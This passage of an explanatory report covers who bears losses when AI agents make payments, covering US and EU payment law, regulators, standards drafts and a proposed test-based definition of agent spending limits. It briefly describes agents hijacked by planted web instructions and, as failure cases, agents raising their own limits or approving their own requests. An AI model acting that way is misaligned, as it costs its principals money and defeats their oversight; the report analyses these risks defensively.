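1. Did the company authorise the order, or does agency law bind the company to it? If so, the company bears the payment.
2. If not, did the bank follow an agreed procedure in good faith, and was the procedure commercially reasonable? If so, the company normally bears the payment anyway.
3. Can the company prove that the order didn't come from someone it had entrusted with payments, or from someone who gained access through its own systems? If so, the bank bears the loss after all.

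A court decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable partly by considering the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments. A procedure that suited 20 payments a day might therefore no longer be reasonable once an agent sends 2,000.

The second step also requires the bank to follow written agreements and instructions that restrict which orders it may accept, provided it has had a reasonable chance to act on them. This gives a legal reason to place limits outside the agent. Suppose a company tells its invoice agent never to pay more than $5,000, but doesn't tell the bank. If the agent sends a correctly signed order for $50,000, the bank can enforce it. If the bank had agreed to refuse the agent's orders above $5,000, accepting this one would break that agreement, so the bank couldn't rely on the signature alone.

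### Europe: one code for one amount and one payee

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a person who starts an electronic payment generally has to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are. This is strong customer authentication. For online payments, a technical regulation from 2018 adds a requirement called dynamic linking:

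- The payer must see the amount and the payee.
- The authentication must produce a code specific to that amount and that payee.
- The provider must accept the code only for the amount and payee to which the payer agreed.
- Any change to either one must make the code invalid.

ChatGPT Wallet's approval step would fit this fairly well, since the user sees the merchant and total before the face scan, but advance permission fits badly. Suppose a user in Paris authorises an agent to buy two concert tickets overnight from one seller for at most €1,000, and the tickets cost €970. The €970 price didn't exist when the user scanned their face, so no code could be specific to it.

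Card payments allow a partial solution. If the final amount is unknown, as with a hotel deposit, the payer can agree to an exact sum for the bank to block, and the code can be specific to that sum. The user could perhaps have had €1,000 blocked for the ticket seller. That wouldn't work if the agent was free to choose the seller, because the code would still need a payee.

Subscriptions avoid repeated authentication because the customer authenticates once and the merchant starts the later payments. An agent that chooses what to buy acts for the payer rather than the merchant, so treating its purchases as merchant-initiated seems strained. Strong authentication also has exemptions for small payments, trusted payees and providers with low fraud rates. If a provider doesn't require strong authentication, the payer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently.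 This gives the provider a reason to be careful about letting agents pay without it. But this rule doesn't help a user who authorised a payment and regrets it.

The EU is replacing the directive with a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position in late October 2026, and the European Parliament's economic affairs committee then endorsed the package. The full Parliament was provisionally due to vote on 14 December. If the regulation is published between mid-January and the end of March 2027, most of it will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. The existing rules will therefore govern agents' payments for about two more years.

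The new regulation entitles consumers to a refund if a fraudster manipulates them by impersonating their bank. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the consumer has to report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and loses the right to a refund if they were grossly negligent. If a fake bank message deceives an agent instead of its user, it is unclear whether the fraudster has manipulated "the consumer".

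### What regulators have said

US regulators have mostly left the existing tests in place. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. It reports that Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a September speech that sign-in checks, liability and fraud were unsolved problems. The same month, Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, said it wasn't the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies not to use agents to shield themselves from blame.

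In the UK, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way agreed with their payment provider, and someone else may start the payment for them. In July 2026 the Treasury asked whether the rules on consent, checks and liability should change for AI agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and by mid-November Chargeflow had found no response from the Treasury.

The European Commission has gone furthest, with its proposal of 11 November 2026 for a Digital Fairness Act. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Article 26 would make companies offer consumers three settings when they first use an agent. The consumer could choose to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet chosen criteria (such as a price above some maximum), or none. This would govern the contract rather than the payment, so a consumer who chose the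 last setting might still have to authenticate each payment under the separate payment rules.

CERRE, a European policy research centre, had asked lawmakers to clarify whether contracts made through agents are valid, and warned that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide losses between consumer, agent provider and trader. William Fry notes that the proposal leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction would depend on which of 27 legal systems applies.

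Singapore's voluntary governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, gives payments as an example of the actions that make agents riskier than chatbots. It says that humans remain accountable but doesn't settle who bears a loss. India's central bank has a binding rule, though it isn't specific to agents. Since April 2026, digital payments there have generally needed two authentication factors, and when the card isn't physically present, at least one factor must be unique to the transaction. An issuer that doesn't comply must compensate the customer in full for any resulting loss. As in Europe, the transaction-specific factor is hard to reconcile with permission given before anyone has chosen the purchase.

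### Three losses

The table shows whether the user or the bank is likely to bear the loss under the three payment rules when a thief copies an agent's credential, a web page hijacks an agent, or an agent misunderstands its user.

| What went wrong | Consumer account, Regulation E | Business transfer, Article 4A | EU consumer payment, current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | The bank, apart from the consumer's capped share, if the consumer reports in time | The company, if the bank followed the procedure and the thief got the credential from the company's systems | The provider, apart from up to €50, unless the user was grossly negligent |
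| Manipulated agent | Unsettled | Probably the company | Depends on whether the user's consent covered the payment |
| Honest misreading | Probably the consumer | The company | Usually the user |

The hijacked agent is the hardest case under Regulation E. The consumer can argue that the attacker initiated the payment without being given access. The bank can reply that the payment came from the agent, which did have access. The regulation protects consumers when a fraudster tricks them into handing over a card or code, but here the attacker never obtains the code and only influences the software that holds it. The company has a weaker argument under Article 4A, because the order came through its own system, and the third step protects the company only when its own people and systems weren't the source.

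In the EU, a user who approved the exact amount and payee has authorised the payment, even if a hijacked agent misled them. If the agent paid alone under an exemption from strong authentication, the user can argue that their consent didn't cover a payment to a stranger. The user then has a good claim to a refund, because the provider didn't require that authentication.

If an agent simply misreads the user's instructions, the user has little basis for disputing the payment with the bank, but may have a claim against the company that provided the agent. Goodwin regards this as the main unresolved risk. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated preference but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The passenger could argue that the ticket had to be usable, even though nobody wrote that down. A court would have to consider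 what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

Most purchases are too small to justify a lawsuit. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that participants at its 2025 symposium doubted that consumers would bring many small claims, partly because online services often require arbitration and restrict class actions. A user with a valid claim over a bad $400 booking may therefore never recover the money.

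### Who should pay

The simplest way to allocate losses is to make the user responsible. The Paypers reports that Coinbase says users of its trading agents direct all agent activity and assume the risk of the resulting transactions. According to Chargeflow, Visa's October 2026 rules also make the cardholder responsible for what an agent's provider does, though they require the provider to follow only the cardholder's criteria. Neither company can contract out of US consumer protection law. But its protections may not apply to a payment that counts as authorised, and the Consumer Bankers Association says it is uncertain how far Regulation E covers cryptocurrency.

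This allocation works fairly well for a $10 data budget, but less well for expensive mistakes that the user can't prevent. A user can't inspect the model or make it resistant to planted instructions, and a provider that never pays for these mistakes has less reason to prevent them.

Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. On the earlier assumptions, errors cost an average of $24 per $2,400 flight booking, and a $2 review by the family prevents half of that, or $12. If the provider can compare the dates automatically for 10 cents and catch 80% of the errors, it prevents $19.20. The provider is then the better party to make liable, because otherwise it could save 10 cents by skipping a check that would save the family an average of $19.20. If the mistake arose because the family wrote "next Friday", the family could have prevented it with almost no effort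 by giving the date.

Somebody has to establish these facts after every loss, so Wagman wants the allocation settled in advance. Whoever stored the credentials could bear the loss if they are stolen, the agent's provider could bear it if the agent misreads clear instructions, and the user could bear it if a reasonable person could read the instructions in two ways. People would still dispute which instructions were clear, but there would be fewer disputes than if each case were decided without such rules. Chargeflow reports a narrower proposal from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which asked the CFPB to change Regulation E so that consumers who use an approved agent keep their rights to have errors corrected.

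Card networks used a third model when they introduced chip cards, shifting certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever side hadn't adopted the chip. A shop that still relied on the magnetic stripe might have to pay for fraud that a chip reader would have stopped. This gave shops a strong reason to upgrade, and the rule was easy to apply because a terminal either could read chips or couldn't.

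A similar rule for agents could make a merchant bear the loss on an order if the merchant didn't check for a mandate, or make a provider bear it if the provider didn't issue one. This should help prevent losses that the check would catch, such as an order from a thief who doesn't have the agent's key. It would do little to prevent losses from an agent's honest misreading of a request, because a mandate with the wrong dates passes the same check. Once everyone has adopted the standard, another rule would be needed to assign the remaining losses.

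### A duty of loyalty

A human agent generally has to put the principal's interests first. An agent paid by someone else has to disclose the payment and get the principal's informed consent. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of an estate agent who helps a buyer but receives a commission from another party. Software isn't a legal agent, so it is uncertain whether anyone owes this duty when an AI agent recommends a hotel that pays for placement. A company that calls its product the consumer's agent but hides such payments might still break the US rules against deceptive practices.

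Wagman's proposed duty of loyalty is modelled on the disclosure and best-interest rules for brokers and financial advisers. Article 26 of the EU proposal contains a version of this duty. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if the consumer had chosen to dispense with confirmation. William Fry says this would make autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted", because an agent funded by commissions would have to keep asking for confirmation, unlike one funded by subscriptions.

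They also note that a retailer's own assistant might never be able to buy the retailer's goods without confirmation, because it has an obvious interest in selling them. Requiring confirmation may be excessive for a weekly order of milk, where the customer already knows whose assistant it is.

A duty of loyalty also would not cover honest mistakes. An agent funded entirely by subscriptions could book the wrong weekend without any conflict of interest. Human agents owe a separate duty of care, and lawmakers who wanted providers to pay for such mistakes would need to impose a similar duty too.

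## Why the industry has not agreed, and which bodies are writing standards

Card networks decided who would pay for counterfeit cards without waiting for lawmakers, and companies could settle some of the open questions about agents the same way. Several standards bodies have been working on parts of the problem since late 2025, but most of their work on agents was still in draft as of December 2026. None appears to have defined how tightly an agent must be constrained before it may spend money.

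### Six bodies and their drafts

The FIDO Alliance is the industry group behind passkeys, which let people log in with a face scan or fingerprint instead of a password. EMVCo writes technical specifications for card payments. NIST is the US government's standards agency. The OpenID Foundation develops ways to log in and present digital credentials. According to InfoQ, the Linux Foundation now hosts the x402 protocol among its open-source projects.

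| Body | What it would standardise | Who leads | Latest published stage | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO, Agentic Authentication group | How users delegate to agents, and how services recognise those agents | Chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI; vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta | Formed in April 2026, with no timetable | How much an agent should be free to spend |
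| FIDO, Payments group | Signed instructions for agents' purchases | Chairs from Mastercard and Visa | Reviewing AP2 (version 0.2) and Verifiable Intent (version 0.1), with no timetable | Adequate limits, and who bears a loss |
| EMVCo | A shared record of what a cardholder has authorised | Six card networks own it; Clinton Allen chairs its task force | Draft framework; comments closed on 30 September 2026 | Payments that don't use cards |
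| x402 Foundation | Requests for payment over the web, and the replies | Coinbase and Cloudflare developed x402; the Linux Foundation hosts it | Version 2 | Total spending, and how payments relate to each other |
| NIST | Baseline requirements for identifying agents and establishing delegation | Ryan Galluzzo leads its identity programme | Summary of comments on a February 2026 concept paper | Which evidence to require, and when |
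| IETF | Signed requests from bots, and a payment scheme for the web | Open working groups | Working-group draft on bots; draft on payments | Whether anyone authorised the purchase |
| OpenID Foundation | How a wallet presents a signed credential | Its members | A credential protocol, OpenID4VP, that isn't specific to agents | What a credential should let an agent buy |

FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the authentication group on 28 April 2026 and said that its payments group would write specifications for agents' purchases. Google donated AP2 at the same time, about seven months after launching it, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. The Paypers expects several companies, instead of Google alone, to shape later versions of AP2. But the donation did not make AP2 a FIDO standard, because the payments group still has to review and develop both contributions. A company that says it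 supports AP2 is following a draft that may change. The alliance promised progress reports but gave no date for a finished specification.

Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, wants this work to prevent what he calls "semantic fragmentation", in which each protocol represents consent and limits in its own way.

FIDO is also preparing to certify digital wallets, which its chief executive calls the organisation's next major programme, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO sets out certification framework for digital identity wallets*. Part of this work would let a wallet identify which organisation is asking for a credential, and OpenID4VP already supports signed statements about the requester. Identifying the requester could stop a wallet from giving a customer's details to a fake shop, but a certified wallet could still hold a mandate with no spending limit.

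### What EMVCo's Intent Services would add

EMVCo (2025) said in November 2025 that it was working on payments by AI agents, and it published a draft framework on 1 September 2026. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own EMVCo. The draft creates no new requirements for merchants, but it could lead to technical specifications, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*.

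A signed mandate can prove that a user allowed an agent to spend $400 a month on groceries, but it can't show how much is left. EMVCo (2026) proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where the companies involved in a payment can register, look up and update what the consumer authorised.

Suppose the user allows the agent to pay with either of two cards from different banks. By the 20th of the month, the agent has spent $250 on one card and $100 on the other, and it now wants to place a $90 order with the second card. The second bank has seen only $100 of spending, so it would approve the order, although the total would reach $440. With a shared record, the payment might go roughly like this:

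1. When the user approves the $400 budget, the wallet registers it and receives a reference.
2. The shop sends that reference to the bank with the $90 charge.
3. The bank looks up the record, sees that the agent has already spent $350, and declines.
4. The first shop later refunds $60 for spoiled food, and the record falls to $290. The agent can now place the $90 order.

This would fix the weakness in AP2 described earlier, that two card providers may each count only their own payments. The service would have to reserve money in the same step as it checks the budget, or two orders that arrived together could both pass. The companies would also have to decide who may read the record, because a list of everything someone has asked an agent to buy reveals a lot about that person. EMVCo mentions "authorised retrieval".

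EMVCo limits this work to cards. If the agent paid for $90 of groceries in stablecoins, the card record would still show $350, even though the user had spent $440.

EMVCo may later add ways to identify an agent and to mark payments that come from one. For now it presents Intent Services as a complement to Verifiable Intent. EMVCo's owners include Visa and Mastercard, whose staff also chair the FIDO payments group, so each body should at least know what the other is doing.

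### Work at NIST

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and asked for comments. It received about 650 emails, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). In August the center wrote about problems it was seeing in practice, such as people sharing too many of their credentials with agents. It later published a summary of the comments.

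Galluzzo said that people disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or write new ones, though more favoured adapting. NIST plans to cover consumers as well as companies. It also wants to examine giving agents only the access they need, through credentials issued at the moment of use, which resemble the scoped keys described earlier. Galluzzo also warned against "consent exhaustion", where people approve so many requests that they stop paying attention.

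### Connecting what already exists

Some companies are trying to link existing protocols instead of waiting for a common one. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reported in September that the three companies wanted to simplify agents' transactions for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces while keeping strong guardrails. If this succeeds, a shop could accept agents from several payment programmes with less work. But translating between two protocols preserves only the limits that both support. If one protocol has a monthly budget and the other has only a maximum per payment, somebody has to drop the budget, reject the order or keep the running total elsewhere.

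PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported on 22 November that rival AI companies were also working together on protocols that would let their agents talk to each other. But OpenAI said on 1 December that it wanted its dots to communicate with each other but wasn't actively working on it, according to Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026).

Rival companies already take part in the Agentic AI Foundation. OpenAI says agents could end up in separate, incompatible systems without common conventions and neutral governance. A2A, a Google protocol that lets agents delegate tasks to each other, joined in August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). By late October the foundation hosted ten projects. The four newest cover connections to models, reusable guidance for agents, training environments and isolated places to run tasks,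 according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). A user could not learn from any of these how much money an agent can lose.

### Different payment rails and different harms

The simplest explanation for the lack of agreement is that only some payments can be reversed. This helps explain why EMVCo's draft covers what happens after a card transaction, while x402 has no procedure for getting money back. This difference also gives stablecoin users a good reason to set lower spending limits.

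But companies disagree even when they use the same payment rail. At launch, ChatGPT Wallet required a person to approve every purchase, while Walmart's customers can let an agent buy on its own up to a limit. Both use ordinary card payments. Visa and Mastercard offer similar rights to dispute a charge, yet each built its own programme for agents. How easily a payment can be reversed can explain why limits should differ in size, but not why companies define "limit" differently.

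Companies may also disagree because they are trying to prevent different harms. A shop worries about fraudulent bots, a wallet company about stolen keys, and a card issuer about customers who deny making a purchase. Each therefore starts with a different control and calls an agent under that control "constrained."

Soffio (2026), in *FIDO's Agentic Commerce Blueprint Is a Major Step Forward*, lists four things that a protocol for agents should establish: whom the agent acts for, whether the business on the other side is legitimate, what the agent can spend, and what it may do. He thinks AP2 and Verifiable Intent define the last two precisely but depend on someone else having verified the people and businesses. If a criminal opens an account under a false name, every later signature can be valid and still lead back to someone who doesn't exist. Soffio works for Prove, which sells identity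 verification. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a face-verification company, argues that a passkey alone can't show whether a person or an agent approved something, and he recommends checking for a live face. Both may be right, but each describes a problem that his own company sells a product to solve.

Concerns about different harms need not prevent a common standard, though. A car has to meet separate rules for brakes, seat belts and headlights. FIDO's plans already combine agent authentication with user instructions and delegated purchases. So the variety of harms explains why there are so many partial standards, but not why nobody has combined them and said which parts an agent needs.

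### Rivals who chair groups together

Commercial self-interest may also keep companies from agreeing. If people buy through a personal agent, the company that runs it can influence which shops they see and how they pay. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that this could give a few companies extraordinary power. Such a company might prefer a definition of constraint that its own wallet meets and a smaller rival's doesn't. PaymentsJournal notes that Google's donation of AP2, though presented as altruistic, also helps keep Google deeply involved in the field.

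The strongest evidence against this explanation is that competitors often work together. Google, OpenAI and CVS Health co-chair FIDO's authentication group, and Visa and Mastercard co-chair its payments group. In March 2025, OpenAI also announced support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its rival Anthropic had created to connect agents to tools and data. In *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, Dubach took this as a sign that the contest over that kind of protocol was nearly over.

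However, companies that cooperate on standards can still compete elsewhere. Amazon has a vice-chair in FIDO's authentication group, which aims to help services tell legitimate agents from unauthorised ones. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's agent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026). Proof, an identity company, blames the block on an "Agent Evidentiary Gap", meaning that an agent may be able to do more than it can prove its user authorised. If Proof is right, Amazon should admit such agents once a finished standard lets them supply that proof. If Amazon still blocked them, competition would be the better explanation.

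Rivals seem to agree most easily on standards that commit them to very little. AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* points out that neither MCP nor A2A came with a licence fee, a certification programme or governance duties. By early 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits 97 million times a month. In September, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba each launched agent platforms that had almost nothing in common except their use of MCP. Companies can sell to more customers if they agree on a message format, but if they agreed on what counts as adequate constraint, some products already on sale would fail to meet the standard.

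### Who would have to pay

A definition could also determine who pays when something goes wrong. If a standard required a total budget and a provider didn't offer one, a user who lost money could point to the omission. AP2's documentation lists four parties that might be responsible for a bad purchase: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment network. The protocol doesn't choose among them, but its designers aim to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish liability.

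This fits the Coinbase and Visa terms described earlier, which leave much of the responsibility with the user. It may also explain why merchants want their own say. Merchants usually pay when a cardholder wins a dispute, but both chairs of FIDO's payments group come from card networks. In November, MAG, a merchant group, formed a separate partnership on agentic commerce with the Secure Technology Alliance (Pincovski, 2026, *Merchant group joins agentic commerce effort*).

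Liability doesn't fully explain the disagreement, for two reasons. First, a definition would protect some companies as well as expose them to liability. A provider that met the standard could argue that it had taken reasonable care, so careful providers might welcome a definition. Second, companies disagree about constraints even when they can't pass the loss to anyone else. A manufacturer that builds its own purchasing agent and spends its own money still has to choose between a budget, an approval threshold and a list of suppliers, and no standard specifies which would be enough.

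Liability explains fairly well why the card networks share chip specifications through EMVCo but each set their own rules on who bears a loss. If agent payments develop the same way, FIDO and EMVCo could finish their work and a user, a bank and a merchant could still disagree over who bears the loss when an agent books a holiday for the wrong weekend. Biometric Update reports that Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, welcomes the industry's work on evidence but thinks trust will need regulation in the long run.

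### Judgement and money

The last reason the industry has not agreed is that nobody has a good way to measure whether an agent chose well. Kaushik says fraud systems and regulators need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. If the limits are clear, a program can check all of this from signed records, but it can't tell from those checks whether, for example, a hotel the agent booked was a sensible choice.

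Standards bodies sometimes aim to make agents follow the user's intent. FIDO's chief executive says people need to trust that an agent's actions "truly reflect their intent", and Forrest wants to check that an agent does what the user actually intended. But "intent" could mean the text that the user signed, which existing methods can test, or what the user would have wanted on seeing the hotel, for which there is no agreed test. Two companies can therefore both promise to follow a user's intent and mean very different things.

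Companies have a different reason for not agreeing on a total cap, which takes only addition and comparison to check. They would have to decide how much loss is acceptable. A company might not notice a $500 mistake that would leave a student unable to pay rent. Better measurement wouldn't settle how much loss is acceptable, and no standards body is in a good position to choose one figure for both.

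Competition and liability seem to explain why companies avoid saying which constraints are enough, and the difficulty of measuring judgement explains why a standard can't just require good purchases. Differences in payment rails and harms better explain the number of separate drafts. The drafts' age explains why they are unfinished better than any of these five factors. At the start of December, FIDO's authentication group was about seven months old and EMVCo's framework was three months old.

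### What companies are beginning to share

Companies are closest to agreement on signed identity. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Web Bot Auth both use RFC 9421, the IETF's published standard for signing web requests, so they share a way to attach and check signatures. Agents that register on a blockchain still use a different system.

There is a reasonable chance that shops and banks will end up checking the same few kinds of recorded instructions. Google and Mastercard designed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to work together, and the same FIDO group is now reviewing both. The FIDO Alliance notes that Verifiable Intent also draws on standards from EMVCo and the IETF, and EMVCo treats Verifiable Intent as something to build on.

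There is no sign of a similar agreement on what limits are adequate. The drafts let a user specify a maximum, but they don't establish when the user needs one or how large it should be. On liability, Soffio considers the handling of disputes underspecified "across the board", and better records will only partly help.

### Does anyone need a single definition?

Some of this disagreement may be harmless. An agent that buys data for five cents a call and an agent that books a family's flights need different limits, so a rule written for one would probably suit the other badly. On this view, the industry needs common formats for expressing limits, and the people whose money is at risk can choose the limits themselves. MCP and A2A spread widely without a shared definition of a good agent, so common formats for limits may not need one either.

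There is also a case for waiting. Galluzzo said standards are normally much more mature by the time NIST starts this kind of project. Cashfree's wallet, Coinbase's trading limits and ChatGPT Wallet all launched in November 2026, so there is almost no record of how much money people lose with each. Many people haven't started to use agents this way and may not want to. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

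A premature standard could also make agents less safe. Suppose regulators had required a person to approve every payment because the first large wallet worked that way. Users who made many small purchases might have learned to approve them without reading, which is the consent exhaustion that Galluzzo warns about. Companies would have had less reason to develop budgets or better checks, since those wouldn't have counted towards compliance. The large companies that lead these groups could also afford certification more easily than small developers could, which would add to the concentration that Colville fears.

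These are good arguments against a single required level of constraint. They are much weaker against agreeing on what the words mean. Suppose a user sets a limit of "$100" in three products and checks them again after 28 days:

- With a permission for one task, like Cashfree's, an agent can spend at most $100.
- With a weekly allowance like the one planned for Cloudflare Wallets, it can spend up to $500, because 28 days can touch five calendar weeks.
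- With a 24-hour volume limit like Coinbase's, it can make $2,800 of trades, and the losses depend on what happens to prices.

Telling these limits apart doesn't require years of data on losses. Each limit may suit its purpose, but a user who sees only the number can't tell that one allows five times as much spending as another. Companies are already building products and translating between protocols, and every new meaning of "limit" makes a later agreement harder.

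## What a definition would have to specify, and how to test it

A definition could remove the ambiguity in a "$100 limit" without setting the amount. It would list what a company must state about each agent that can spend money and, for each statement, give a test that an outsider could run. A company that stated a maximum loss of $1 million, and could show that its agent can't lose more, would meet the definition, as would one that did the same for $10. Any of the bodies now drafting standards could adopt such a list.

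The list should cover any software, however simple, that can start a payment or commit its principal to one. Gong draws a similar boundary around agent finance, which may include a plain script that controls a wallet but excludes a highly autonomous customer-service bot that can't create obligations.

### Eight items and their tests

| What the company states | How to test it | Example of a pass | Example of a failure |
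|---|---|---|---|
| Who the responsible principal is | Ask the named person or company to confirm that it answers for the agent's payments | A company signs to accept responsibility | The only name is a blockchain address |
| Which acts the agent may perform | Submit payments on and off the list, and count the wrong results | Every forbidden test payment fails and every permitted one succeeds | The agent may do "whatever procurement requires" |
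| The maximum loss | Let a runaway test program spend from copies of all the agent's accounts | The company states $500, and the program can't spend more | Each of three sub-agents can spend $500 |
| Where the rules are enforced | Replace the model with a program that tries to break each rule | The wallet refuses | The rule exists only in the model's instructions |
| Who can change the rules | Try to raise a limit with every login and file the agent can reach | All attempts fail | The agent can read the inbox that receives login codes |
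| How long revocation takes | Revoke access during a stream of test payments, and time the last one that succeeds | 40 seconds, against a stated maximum of 60 | Payments continue for an hour, until a token expires |
| When a person must decide | Insert purchases that should need approval, some of them wrong | All of them reach a person, who refuses at least the stated share of wrong ones | The agent can approve its own request |
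| What record the company keeps | Give an outsider ten past payments to reconstruct | The outsider can explain all ten | The log has amounts and payees but no instructions |

Only a test as harsh as replacing the model with a hostile program can show whether the wallet enforces a limit or the model merely happens to follow it.

The maximum loss takes the most work, because an agent may draw on several sources of money. Let $L_j$ be the most it can lose from source j, using the worst-case formulas for spending limits, and let D be the most it can commit its principal to pay later. If the sources are separate, the total is

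$$L = \sum_j L_j + D$$

Suppose an agent has a $300 prepaid wallet and a virtual card with a rolling cap of $200 a day. Staff may need 60 hours to notice a problem and stop the card, which is long enough for the agent to spend the cap three times, or $600. The agent may also sign subscriptions that cost up to $240 in total. Its maximum loss is therefore $1,140, although the company might describe it as an agent with a $200 limit. Sub-agents that share the wallet don't raise this maximum, but a sub-agent with its own wallet does. If nothing limits how long staff may take to stop the card, or if the agent can trade futures without a limit on losses, the company must state that there is no maximum.

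The 60 hours include the time before anyone notices, which the revocation test in the table doesn't measure. A company could measure that delay by starting a harmless runaway program at 8 p.m. on a Friday without warning the staff.

Gong lists what market participants need to know about an agent's payment: who authorised it, what mandate limited it, whom the agent chose to pay, whether the service was delivered, and how to reconstruct the events. The record would also need to include the principal's original request. Without it, an outsider couldn't tell that the family in the earlier example had asked for a different weekend.

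### The World Economic Forum's profile

The closest published match to this list is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, from the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini. A profile is a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow, so the same software can have a different profile for each job. It has seven sections:

- the agent's identity and scope
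- the setting in which it works
- its authority, including which events need a checkpoint
- the controls that enforce that authority
- the test evidence, and what further evidence would justify more authority
- monitoring, incidents and changes
- approvals, and the dates or events that require new ones

Each section has a completion test. The controls section, for example, is complete only when nobody can bypass the controls in normal operation and the company has tested that it can pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down safely. The owner of the deployment and the person accountable for its risk must both approve the plan before work goes ahead.

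The profile treats agents that work together as one system. A helper agent may do only what its own profile and the profile of the agent that called it both allow. The World Economic Forum warns, however, that individually certified components can still break a company's policies when they work together. The runaway test should therefore include the whole group.

Of the eight items, the profile covers responsibility, enforcement and records best. It is weaker on the amount at risk. Companies "may" set spending caps, so a completed profile could have no maximum loss. Companies must also be able to revoke access "without delay", but one company could take this to mean within a second and another within an hour. The World Economic Forum recommends rotating the people who review an agent's requests for approval and testing them on cases with known answers, but it sets no minimum score.

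Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* uses two more of Andon Labs' shop agents to explain why companies need such a profile. Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm, ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu. Luna, which runs a shop in San Francisco, set prices that made poor economic sense. Duet blames unclear boundaries, loose objectives and too little oversight. This explanation is only partly convincing in Mona's case, since any profile for a café manager would permit buying supplies. A budget would have limited the waste, but preventing it would have required a more specific rule, such as a ban on buying ingredients that aren't in a recipe.

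### Authority that depends on current evidence

A profile can become outdated between reviews. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes adjusting an agent's authority whenever the evidence behind it stops applying. The principal sets a ceiling, and a separate policy determines how much of it the agent may use at the moment. If $A_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the ceiling and $A_t$ the agent's authority at time t, then

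$$A_t \preceq A_{\text{ceiling}}$$

where the symbol means "no more permissive in any respect". New evidence can restore or increase the agent's authority, but only up to the ceiling.

The important distinction is between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. Suppose a company tested a trading agent in calm markets. If prices then start to swing wildly, the test results are still genuine, but they don't show how the agent will behave now. Shajari simulated such a change with a prototype:

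1. In normal conditions, the ceiling was $30,000 and the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself.
2. When the market moved outside the tested conditions, the maximum order fell to $1,000. The agent could only propose simulated orders, which needed a person's approval.
3. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier authority.

After the same change, a second policy, for a principal willing to take more risk, let the agent continue live trading with orders of up to $5,000. The limit therefore depends on the principal's risk tolerance as well as the evidence.

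The prototype also gives each set of limits a version number. If the limits change after the agent gets approval for an order but before it places the order, the gateway to the broker rejects the order. This prevents the agent from using an outdated approval when revocation is slow. Changes unrelated to the evidence, such as a new colour theme on the dashboard, don't affect the agent's authority.

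These results show that the program follows its rules in a few prepared situations. Shajari designed the method, the prototype and the tests, and has applied for patents on related work. The tests used a simulated broker. They also gave the program a direct signal that the market had changed, so they don't show how quickly a real monitor would detect the change. Shajari acknowledges that an attacker might trigger false alarms to stop an agent from trading.

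The stricter policy could also trap the principal in a losing position, because an agent holding $60,000 of falling shares couldn't place a live order to sell them. A person would have to be available to do it. Like any cap on trades, these limits don't set a maximum loss, so the company would still have to state one.

### One minimum or several levels

A single minimum standard would be easy for shops and banks to use, because an agent would either meet it or not. But it would either be too weak for agents that pay invoices or make it too expensive to certify an agent with a $10 data budget. Graded levels fit different uses better, but a label such as "level 3" can hide which limits the agent has, as a single scale of autonomy does.

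A definition can combine the two approaches by requiring all eight items to be stated for every agent, and requiring more proof as the maximum loss rises. A company might test its own agent if the maximum loss is $100, but need an outside tester above $10,000. The maximum loss should be added up across all of a principal's agents. Otherwise, a company could stay at the lowest level by running 1,000 agents with a maximum loss of $100 each.

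The EU already uses a graded system of this kind for payment providers. A provider can skip strong customer authentication for an online payment if its fraud rate is low enough, the amount is below a threshold, and a real-time check finds nothing suspicious. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets these maximum fraud rates:

| Payments up to | Cards | Credit transfers |
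|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

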